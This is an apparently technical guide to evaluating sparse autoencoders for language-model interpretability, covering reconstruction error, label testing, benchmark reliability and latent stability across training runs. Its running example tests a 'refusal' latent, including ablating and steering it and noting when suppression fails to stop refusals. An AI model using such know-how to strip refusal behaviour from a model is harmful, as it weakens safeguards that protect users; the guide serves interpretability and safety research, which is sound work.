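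The unfiltered figures matter to anyone who splices Qwen-Scope reconstructions into the model. In the GPT-2 control, splicing at every token raised the prediction loss to 5.32, compared with 4.11 for a standard SAE. It is safer to keep the original activations at tokens with extreme norms and use the SAE at the others.

Unfiltered total FVU can also mislead in the other direction. At layer 30, the SAE with an L0 of 50 scored 0.284 without the extreme tokens and 0.074 with them, so including 0.8% more tokens made it look almost four times better. Approximating content FVU as FVU / (1 − w) is unreliable for these SAEs too, because it assumes that they reconstruct the dominant direction well. At layer 7, the approximation implies that content FVU is about 345 times total FVU, but Delisle and Tan measured a ratio of 175 because roughly half of the error was along that direction. It is therefore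 better to compute content FVU directly.

### Training an SAE without the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan propose a fix they call bypass:

1. Compute the mean activation x̄ and the dominant direction v on the training data.
2. Subtract the mean from each activation, and then the part along v.
3. Train the SAE on what remains.
4. When using the SAE, add the mean and the original part along v back to its output.

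The last step is necessary because the model depends on the dominant direction. When Delisle and Tan fixed the value along that direction at its average in the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, prediction loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44.

Bypass reduced content FVU by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 0.330 to 0.218, and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other eight models in that test. Delta loss fell by 44% in Qwen, from 0.115 to 0.065, and by 0.6% to 10.6% in the other eight. Part of the gain comes from freeing capacity that the dominant direction had taken up. In the standard SAEs for three of the models, about 63 of the 64 latents active on tokens with massive activations were at least slightly aligned with that direction. Bypass also stores one extra number per token. When it used 63 latents plus that number, to match the 64 latents in the standard SAEs, it kept 99.4% of the improvement in Qwen and 68% to 80%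 in three other models.

Better reconstruction did not make the latents much more useful as classifiers. On four text classification tasks, probes on 20 latents differed by less than one percentage point on average between standard and bypass SAEs. The method requires retraining, so it is mainly useful to people who train their own SAEs. Those who download one can still measure content FVU. They also have reason to be wary of lists of its "most important" latents, because the same paper finds that latents which reconstruct the dominant direction often top such lists and fail to recur in a second training run.

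### The error that remains

Even on ordinary tokens, the released SAEs in the table leave between about a tenth and two fifths of the content unexplained. Using Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs, Engels and colleagues found that SAE error is partly predictable from the activation, so users can't ignore it as they could random noise. They took about 247,000 activations from the Pile, skipping the first 200 positions of each text, and fitted a linear map from the activation to the SAE's error on 150,000 of them. On the rest, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and about half in a typical case. The squared length of the error was easier to predict. A linear function of the activation explained 80% to 95% of its variance in most layers, but did worse in the first and last few.

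SAEs fail systematically, and whole groups of directions may be missing from their reconstructions. Engels and colleagues found that shrinkage doesn't fully explain the error, although Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the originals. The predicted error had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the activation, whereas shrinkage alone would give a value near 1.

A wider SAE from the same suite may not help much with a difficult passage. Engels and colleagues found that wide and narrow SAEs have their largest errors on mostly the same tokens. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the part of the error that a linear map can't predict stayed roughly constant as width increased at a fixed L0. New SAEs trained on this nonlinear part reconstructed their input less well than SAEs trained on the linear part, and their latents scored about five percentage points lower on automated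 interpretability. The nonlinear part may therefore contain few concepts that an SAE can learn. Both parts still matter to the model's predictions, which improved when the researchers added either one back to the reconstruction, roughly in proportion to its size.

For this reason, an intervention on a latent should keep the error term. Any activation equals the reconstruction plus the error, x = x̂ + e. To change latent j from z to z′, the user adds only the difference, where d_j is the latent's decoder direction:

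x′ = x + (z′ − z) d_j

This is the same as editing the reconstruction and adding e back. If the user leaves e out, both the edit and the missing error change the model's behaviour, and the missing error can have the larger effect. In Delisle and Tan's standard SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B, splicing in the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.115 nats. Removing one of the 50 most important latents among those not aligned with the dominant direction raised it by only 0.018 nats on average. Comparing the edited reconstruction with the untouched model would therefore mostly measure the effect of leaving out e.

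Keeping the error term can leave part of a concept in place when researchers try to remove it. Suppose a refusal direction has a strength of 10 in the activation, and the latent accounts for 7 of it. Setting the latent to zero leaves the other 3 in e, so the model may still refuse. That result would not show that the latent is unrelated to refusal. To test whether the latents alone are enough to produce a behaviour, researchers have to leave the error out and use the unedited reconstruction as the baseline.

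### What to measure, and what the results permit

A user can take the measurements in this order, all on text from the intended use:

1. **Activation lengths and w.** Plot the length of the activation at each token, leave out the tokens that the trainers left out, and compute w on the rest. If w is below 10%, total FVU understates the content error by a factor of at most about 1.1, and either score will do.
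2. **Content FVU.** There is no agreed pass mark, so compare the result with other SAEs at the same site and a similar L0.
3. **Delta loss.** Keep the original activations at the excluded tokens, and report the tokens that matter for the task separately.
4. **The error term.** Train a linear probe to detect the concept from e alone.

| Content FVU | Delta loss | What the user can do next |
|---|---|---|
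| Low | Low | Test individual latents. Once a latent has passed, its absence on a text is some evidence that the concept is absent. |
| Low | High | Read the latents, but keep the error term in every edit. Find the tokens where the loss rises, since a small error there affects something the model relies on. |
| High | Low | Test and use the latents that are active, but don't conclude from a missing latent that the model lacks the concept. |
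| High | High | Check the setup again, then try another layer, L0 or suite. |

If the scores are good on average but poor on the tokens that matter, the poor scores should determine which row applies. The probe's result can change the plan even when both scores are low. If the probe can detect refusal from the error term, a detector built only on latents discards usable information, and suppressing those latents may not stop the model from refusing.

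## Testing what a latent responds to and does

An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still contain latents with wrong labels. Before using a "refusal" latent, a safety researcher needs to know when it is active, which refusals it misses, and how changing it affects the model.

### How models write and score labels

Released suites contain millions of latents, so researchers automate both labelling the latents and checking the labels, a process called automated interpretability, or autointerp. One language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes an explanation. A second model uses the explanation to predict which passages in a new set activate the latent. The explanation's score is the share of correct predictions.

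For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues showed a model some passages where the latent was active and some where it was not, and asked it to explain the latent. They then gave the model that explanation with a shuffled list of passages and asked which ones activate the latent.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar procedure in more detail. The researchers picked 200 latents at random from each SAE. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini explained each latent based on up to 15 of the passages that activated it most. They tested each explanation on 50 passages that activate the latent at varying strengths and 50 random passages that don't. A standard SAE scored 0.90 on average.

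A label can score highly and still be far too broad, like the "stop" explanation that Gao and colleagues describe. Suppose a latent is active only when the model refuses questions about weapons, and its label is "refusals". All 50 active passages fit the label and random passages almost never do, so the label scores highly.

The score is also a poor measure of how often the latent misses the concept. Suppose the latent is active on only a tenth of all refusals, and one passage in 1,000 contains a refusal. About 95% of test sets will then have no refusal among their 50 inactive passages, so the misses won't lower the score. To count misses, someone building a detector has to start from passages that contain the concept, rather than from passages that activate the latent, as autointerp does.

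Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that latents which reappear in separately trained SAEs score higher than those that don't. The scores therefore carry some information, and a high score is a reason to test a latent further.

### Four tests of what a latent responds to

A team studying refusal in Gemma 3 4B IT could test a candidate latent as follows, using conversations in the model's chat format.

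1. **Read examples from the whole range of activations.** If the latent's values go up to 40, read ten passages with values between 0 and 5, ten between 5 and 10, and so on, and count how many tokens fall in each band. The top examples may all be refusals while most of the active tokens, with values below 5, are in ordinary apologies. A cutoff of 5 might then make the latent usable.
2. **Try near misses.** These are passages that resemble the concept without containing it, such as an apology for a mistake, a story in which a character refuses to help, or a safe answer to a question about explosives. Random passages are too easy to tell apart from refusals.
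3. **Look for missed cases.** Collect refusals without using the latent, for example by sending the model several hundred harmful requests and having a person mark the refusals. Record how often the latent is active on each topic.
4. **Use new text.** Fix the cutoff, then repeat the measurements on conversations that played no part in choosing the latent, including other languages and longer conversations.

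The refusal study in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* shows why near misses matter. Its candidate latents came from a single exchange about hacking into a computer system, in which the assistant apologises and declines, so each latent could represent refusal, apology or hacking. Answers generated while steering with these latents counted as refusals if they contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", so a latent that only makes the model apologise would also pass.

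### Why rare targets produce many false alarms

Suppose a latent is active on 95% of target passages and on 1% of all others. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it classifies 97% of passages correctly. If only one passage in 1,000 is a target, a million passages give these counts:

| | Latent active | Latent inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target passages | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Other passages | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

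Of the latent's 10,940 alarms, 950 are correct, so its precision is about 8.7%. That could be good enough for choosing which conversations a person should read, since a flagged passage is 87 times as likely to be a target as a random one. It would be a poor basis for blocking answers automatically.

For half its alarms to be correct, the latent could be active on only about 0.095% of non-target passages. A latent that stays off on 50 random passages could still have a false alarm rate of almost 6%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a researcher needs about 3,000 non-target passages with no false alarms.

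### Ablation and steering

A latent can detect refusals reliably without affecting whether the model refuses. To test whether the model depends on it, researchers ablate it (set its value to zero) while keeping the SAE's error term, then compare the refusal rate on harmful requests before and after. They should also ablate other latents with similar values on the same tokens, since removing any large contribution may change the answer. A model that still refuses may be relying on other latents or on the error term.

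In models with massive activations, ablation can also exaggerate the importance of latents that help rebuild the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan call these latents "tiles" when they are only partly aligned with that direction. The tiles' components in other directions cancel. For example, suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and two latents have directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), both with a value of 10. Together they contribute (12, 0). Ablating the first leaves (6, −8), which has a large component in a direction where there was none before.

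In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each important latent that is perpendicular to the dominant direction. This reproduced 88% to 100% of the average increase in prediction loss, as you would expect if the damage came from broken cancellation. Tiles made up about 1% of active latents, but in one model their share of the total ablation effect was 66 times that. A quick check is to square the cosine similarity between the latent's decoder direction and the dominant direction. None of the ten models had tiles with a value below 0.01. If the value is between 0.01 and 0.6, researchers need to rule out another explanation for a large ablation effect before treating it as evidence about a concept.

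Steering tests whether adding the latent's direction is enough to cause the behaviour. The control is to add random directions of the same length, with the same multiplier, at the same tokens. This control is needed because a large enough push in almost any direction can disrupt the model, and confused answers may look like refusals. If the latent's direction were no different from a random one, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of causing more refusals than all 19 random directions it was compared with.

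Models tend to be less sensitive to random directions than to ones their activations use, so it is worth also steering with the decoder directions of some unrelated latents. Someone who doesn't know which latent was used should judge the answers. The test should include harmless requests to show whether steering has simply made the model worse at answering.

### Feature absorption

The inputs a latent misses can follow a pattern because of feature absorption, in which a specific latent activates instead of a general one. David Chanin, James Wilken-Smith and colleagues described this in *A is for Absorption*, a study of how models represent a word's first letter. First letters make a good test because the right answer is known for every word.

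In one study, researchers trained linear probes to find the direction for each first letter, then looked for SAE latents that detect the same letters. Some latents seemed to represent a first letter, such as "starts with S", but were inactive on particular words that start with it. On the word "short", for instance, a latent for that word was active instead, and its decoder direction included the information that the word starts with S.

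The sparsity objective rewards this arrangement. Let (1, 0) be the direction for "starts with S" and (0, 1) the direction for everything else about the word "short". The activation on "short" is then (1, 1), and on another S word it is (1, 0), ignoring that word's own meaning. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs two latents on "short". Now suppose the "short" latent writes (1, 1) instead, and the S latent has the encoder direction (1, −1):

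| | S latent | "short" latent | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another S word, (1, 0) | 1 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| "short", (1, 1) | 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0 | 1 | (1, 1) |

The autoencoder still reconstructs both words exactly, but "short" now needs only one latent, so training favours the version in which the S latent does not fire on "short".

Reading the passages where the S latent is active would never reveal the problem, since they all contain an S word. Similarly, a general refusal latent might stay off when the model refuses to write malware, because a malware-refusal latent already includes the refusal direction. The test for missed cases would then show a low detection rate on that topic.

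A researcher can find the latent responsible by using the refusal direction from the layer search. For each missed refusal, they multiply each active latent's value by the dot product of its decoder direction and the refusal direction. Latents with large results are adding refusal to the reconstruction, so a detector needs to include them.

### Random models and random dictionaries

In 2025, Heap and colleagues tested whether autointerp scores depend on a language model having learned anything by training SAEs on transformers with random weights. The latents were about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. Gerasimov and colleagues cite this as a reason to include random models as controls. Latents from an untrained transformer can be interpretable because the transformer still gives each token its own vector, so an SAE can learn a latent that is active on one word and is easy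 to label. A good autointerp score therefore shows that a latent has a describable pattern in the text, but not that the model learned the concept or uses it.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three controls:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the decoder directions stay at random values while the encoder trains.
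- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder directions stay random while the thresholds and the decoder train.

The table gives average results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. Probing means classifying text from one or five latents, and the editing score measures how well changes to the latents alter one fact in the model's answer and leave others alone. For each control, it shows the version that Korznikov and colleagues used in their main experiments:

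| | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The Soft-Frozen SAE also scored 0.88 on autointerp, compared with 0.90 for the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the controls match trained SAEs and that current tests can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They describe this as a criticism of the tests and do not reject SAEs as a method.

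Saying that the controls "match" trained SAEs overstates these results. No single control comes close on every measure, since the Frozen Decoder scored best of the controls at probing and the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored best at editing. Across two models, three layers and several controls, the trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at one-latent probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Each comparison used only three training runs, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equal.

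The Soft-Frozen control is also less random than its name suggests, because training can partly align every latent with a concept. A decoder direction can be 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times the concept's direction, which gives it a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the concept. The closest of 73,728 purely random directions would reach only about 0.1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a concept's direction has practically no chance of lying within the allowed distance of any random start, which rules out a full match in practice but still allows this partial one.

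The editing scores need a baseline too. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. The trained SAE scores 0.22 above this baseline and the Frozen Decoder 0.054 above it, about a quarter as much. At layer 19, trained SAEs and controls all scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so we can't use that layer to judge which dictionary is better.

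The probing results are harder to dismiss. The Frozen Encoder's best single latent classified text with 64% accuracy, even though its latents respond to random directions. The trained SAE reached 72%, and guessing would give 50%. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept. A team that searches 65,000 latents for the best refusal detector should therefore run the same search over 65,000 random directions, with thresholds that make them active as often as the latents. It should then check on new text that the chosen latent beats the best random direction.

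Korznikov and colleagues also answer the objection that SAEs might represent concepts with groups of latents rather than single ones. They reply that people label and steer individual latents, and that even with five latents, the best control was only 3.0% to 7.9% behind the trained SAE.

Their experiment on artificial data is stronger evidence against relying on reconstruction. They built activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with 20 active at a time. A BatchTopK SAE of the right width and L0 explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions. When some directions were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%, mostly the common ones, but safety researchers often look for rare concepts.

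### SAEBench

Researchers usually compare whole SAEs with SAEBench, a collection of tests that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025. Besides reconstruction, it has six tests of general quality:

- **Sparse probing** picks the k latents that best predict a property, such as whether a text is in French, and trains a classifier on those latents alone. It uses five datasets.
- **sae-probes**, a later addition, does the same on 113 datasets and uses cross-validation to choose the classifier's settings.
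- **Autointerp** labels and scores 1,000 randomly chosen latents.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** trains a classifier for a property such as profession on data where it always coincides with another, such as gender. It then sets to zero the N latents most associated with gender, and measures how much this improves the classifier on balanced data.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** trains one classifier for each of several professions. It removes the N latents that matter most to one classifier, and subtracts the average damage to the others from the damage to that one.
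- **RAVEL** edits latents to change one fact, for example so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French. The "cause" score measures whether the intended fact changes, "isolation" whether other facts survive, and "disentangle" is the average of the two.

SAEBench also includes separate tests for absorption, for unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) and for structure among latents.

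Chanin (2026), who also co-authored SAEBench, checked these six tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds, so any change in the score was noise. He also tracked scores through training, during which a good measure should generally improve. Finally, he trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known directions and checked whether the better SAEs scored higher. This last check excluded autointerp and RAVEL, which need real text or a real language model.

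In the table, the smallest reliable gap is the difference that two SAEs must show, with one run each, before noise becomes an unlikely explanation. The correlation is with how closely the SAE's decoder directions match the true ones:

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable gap | Correlation with true quality | Chanin's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.008 | Not tested separately | Report |
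| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.012 | 0.49 to 0.87 at k = 16 | Report |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.706 | 0.004 | No result | Report |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.016 | No result | Report |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.075 | No result | Avoid |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65, but −0.64 at N = 500 | Avoid |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.039 | −0.03 | Avoid |

At TPP's standard setting, the smallest reliable difference between two scores is larger than the score itself. When N was 50 or more, TPP scores fell during training for all four SAE designs that Chanin followed. SCR scores fell for two of the four even at SCR's standard setting. On the artificial data, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true directions, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

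Sparse probing did better, but its scores can reach a ceiling. On single features that the SAEs should have learned, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 at k = 16, although their decoder directions differed widely in quality. Apart from the reconstruction measures, sae-probes separated the four designs best. Autointerp scores varied little between reruns but changed so much during training that they separated the same designs poorly.

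Similar SAEs were hard to tell apart with any of the tests. Chanin trained four variants of one Matryoshka design from three random seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those were reconstruction measures. The other three were RAVEL disentangle and sae-probes with one or five latents. On several tests, a different variant scored best for each seed. A small improvement claimed from one training run per design may therefore be due to chance.

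The audit's training experiments used only Gemma 2 2B, and its artificial features may not behave like those of a real model. SCR's correlation with true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across kinds of artificial data, which suggests that the other correlations could also change.

### What the tests measure, and which to use

Chanin also tested two deliberately broken SAEs. One kept its trained encoder but had its decoder directions shuffled, so each latent wrote another latent's direction. The other had random directions throughout and a threshold that matched the original's L0:

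| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder made no real difference to sparse probing, sae-probes or autointerp, because these tests use only the encoder. They can support a claim that latents detect something, but not a claim that steering with those latents will work. Their reliance on the encoder also explains part of Korznikov and colleagues' result, since an SAE with a frozen random decoder still has a trained encoder. The fully random SAE did clearly worse on probing and autointerp, but 0.744 could look like a good score if reported without the control.

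Content FVU and delta loss remain the most stable scores for choosing between SAEs. A user can add sae-probes for detection and RAVEL disentangle for editing. The data in SAEBench's version of RAVEL was written for Gemma 2 2B, so that version won't work on Gemma 3 without changes. Autointerp is useful for spotting large differences, and there is little reason to run SCR or TPP.

Chanin ran repeated evaluations on two Gemma Scope SAEs from the same layer, one with 16K latents and one with 65K. The narrow SAE scored higher on sparse probing with five latents (0.871 against 0.852) and very slightly higher on sae-probes (0.806 against 0.800). The wide one scored higher on autointerp (0.839 against 0.820) and RAVEL disentangle (0.706 against 0.696). With five runs each, all four differences are larger than the noise by Chanin's formula. A team that wants to detect a concept with a few latents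 would therefore have a reason to start with the narrow SAE, and a team that wants to edit facts would have a reason to start with the wide one.

These scores are all averages over many latents or concepts, and the probing datasets cover subjects such as language, profession and news topics. The scores therefore don't reliably show whether an SAE has a usable refusal latent. For the refusal team, a few hundred labeled refusals and near misses from Gemma 3 4B IT will be more informative than any SAEBench score.

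## Whether a second training run finds the same latents

A latent that passes these tests can still be missing from a second SAE trained identically except for the random seed. This matters little for a refusal detector, which can be tested directly on new text. It matters more for claims about the model itself, such as "the model has no representation of deception", because those should not depend on the SAE's seed.

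### Why the seed matters

Training starts from random decoder directions and adjusts them in small steps. The loss has many local minima, so the starting point affects which one a run reaches.

Two training runs can find different latents when several solutions are equally good. Suppose some activations are spread evenly over a plane, and one run places three latents in it at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Any activation in the plane lies along one of them or between two, so positive multiples of at most two latents reconstruct it exactly. Another run could place its latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees and do equally well. Each latent is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart in the other run, a cosine similarity of 0.5, although both sets span the same plane. An activation at 60 degrees needs one latent in the second SAE and two in the first.

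### How to match latents between runs

The numbering of latents is arbitrary, so latent 500 in one run need not correspond to latent 500 in an independent run. The simplest way to match them is to pair each latent in the first SAE with the latent in the second whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity to its own, but several latents can then match the same one. Hungarian matching pairs each latent with a different one and maximizes the total similarity across pairs.

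For example, suppose two latents in run A have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to one latent in run B, and 0.1 and 0.2 to another. The simple method counts both as shared. Hungarian matching pairs the first with its close match and the second with the other latent, at a similarity of 0.2, so only the first counts. Such cases are rare. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched from one method to the other, the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 97.8%.

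Most studies count two latents as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 46 degrees. Just over half of one direction's squared length can then be perpendicular to the other, and two directions that each match a third can be at right angles to each other. But a match this close is very unlikely to happen by chance. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the closest match among 16,384 random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.14.

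In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested whether matched latents also behave alike. In Pythia-70M, they took latents that had matches in every run and compared their activations with those of their matches, token by token. The median correlation was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-closest latent in the other run. So although the 0.7 threshold allows matched latents to point in noticeably different directions, the pairs it accepts usually respond to the same text.

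With two SAEs loaded in SAELens, which stores each decoder direction as a row, the simple method takes a few lines:

```python
A = torch.nn.functional.normalize(sae_a.W_dec.float(), dim=1)
B = torch.nn.functional.normalize(sae_b.W_dec.float(), dim=1)
best = torch.cat([(a @ B.T).max(1).values for a in A.split(1024)])
sharing = (best[alive] >= 0.7).float().mean()
```

Here `alive` marks the latents in the first SAE that were active at least once on a test sample. Leaving out dead latents can change a study's result considerably.

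### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran Hungarian matching separately on the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this strict rule, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42%, although both had received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

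They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as SAEs were added, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, so further runs would probably keep producing new latents.

Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865, but its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A single SAE can therefore miss concepts that another run would have found. An auditor's failure to find a deception latent in one SAE is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception.

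To measure how often latents recur, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64, varying only the initial weights. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of them. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. They found that 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

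Stable latents accounted for most of the reconstruction. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents were active less often (0.18% of tokens versus 0.44%) and tended to respond to spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11% for stable latents.

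In a control using a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that recurred across seeds fell sharply, but the latents could still get high autointerp scores. Comparing latents across seeds can therefore reveal a failure that autointerp misses.

### Unstable latents can span the same subspace

Unstable latents have some structure in common across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues measured their effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions that a set of directions fills. It was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for the unstable latents and about 80% for the stable ones. The main directions of one run's unstable latents also described the unstable latents of other runs well. Different runs may therefore learn different directions within the same region, as in the example of the plane.

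In an experiment on artificial data, Gerasimov and colleagues built 32-dimensional activations from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 recurred in almost every SAE, but the 20 in the plane had only about a 25% chance of recurring.

But two large subspaces overlap even when they are random, so the overlap between runs should be compared with chance. Delisle and Tan make this comparison for a different group of latents, those most aligned with the direction that carries most of the activation variance. Their overlap score is 1 if the smaller subspace lies inside the larger. Random subspaces with p and q dimensions, in a space of d dimensions, score max(p, q)/d on average. In GPT-2, where the group spanned 455 dimensions, the overlap between runs was 0.68, compared with 0.59 expected by chance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, where it spanned 141 dimensions, the overlap was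 0.36, compared with 0.04. The subspaces from different runs overlap more than random ones would, but they are far from identical.

### Sparsity and the type of SAE

Lim and colleagues trained three SAEs with 8,192 latents at each of three sparsity levels, on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. They counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both other runs. After a billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3.4% at k = 256. At k = 256, 69% of latents were dead, and only about 16% of the live ones were stable. That setting is extreme because it activates 256 latents to describe a 512-dimensional vector.

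Paulo and Belrose also found less sharing at higher k, which seems to conflict with the evidence that many released SAEs have too low an L0. The conflict is much smaller for JumpReLU SAEs, as these results from Gerasimov and colleagues for GPT-2 show:

| SAE type | L0 | FVU | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.167 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.138 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
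| TopK | 64 | 0.108 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.098 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.159 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.116 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.098 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Tripling the L0 of the JumpReLU SAEs barely changed their stability. If the same holds for Gemma 3, users of Gemma Scope 2 have little reason to choose a low L0 to improve reproducibility. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty are the most stable but reconstruct activations less accurately.

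High stability across seeds doesn't prove that the latents are right. When L0 is too low, the training objective favors tilted directions whatever the seed, and feature absorption can recur across seeds because the objective favors it too.

### Training data and weight penalties

Stable latents can require far more training data than good reconstruction does. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from Gemma 2 2B and matched each one to a reference SAE trained on 500 million. At 25 million, reconstruction was close to the reference. But under the strict rule, BatchTopK SAEs shared only 2% of their latents with the reference at 5 million activations, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

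The study varied the amount of data, not the seed, and the runs may have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the runs were independent. SAEs trained from independent seeds could therefore share even fewer latents. Users should be cautious about single latents from SAEs with little training, such as dams2005's Olmo SAEs.

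Training on more data does not entirely remove unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable share fell early in training, then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

Another approach is to penalize the squared size of the SAE's weights in the loss, as Jedryszek and Crook (2026) did in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, this raised strict sharing among live latents from under 2% to about 35%.

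The penalty also killed about 90% of the latents. At k = 40, 1,699 of 16,384 survived. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, but they did not compare their SAEs with ordinary ones of about 1,700 latents.

They also report that steering success rose from 6.3% without the penalty to 13.0% with it. These rates include only latents that received a valid explanation. All 300 sampled latents received one without the penalty, but only 185 of 300 did with it. If the other 115 counted as failures, the success rate with the penalty would be 8%.

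Sharing rates from different papers are hard to compare:

| Study | Model and site | Width | Runs | What counts as shared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131K | 2 | Strict rule | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP | 32K | 2 | Strict rule | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16K | 96 | Decoder match in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |
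| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, residual stream | 8K | 3 | Decoder match in both other runs | 64% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M, residual stream | 16K | 3 | Strict rule, live latents, no weight penalty | Under 2% |

The last two rows are for the same layer of the same model. The stricter rule explains only part of the gap, because Jedryszek and Crook found matches for fewer than 10% of live latents even when they compared decoder directions alone. Width and training length may explain the rest. A published sharing rate is therefore a poor guide to the rate for an SAE trained with different settings.

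### The most important latents can be the least reproducible

Researchers often rank latents by how much ablating each one raises the model's loss, and then study the top of the list. Delisle and Tan found that in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, only 5% to 11% of the 50 highest-ranked latents had a match in another training run, compared with 47% to 63% of the whole dictionary.

Runs find different latents because of the tiles, the latents that together reconstruct the dominant direction. Ablation exaggerates the importance of these latents, and each run can learn a different set. In three dimensions, one run might learn (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), and another (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). Both pairs add up to (1.2, 0, 0), but each latent in one pair has a cosine similarity of only 0.36 with each latent in the other.

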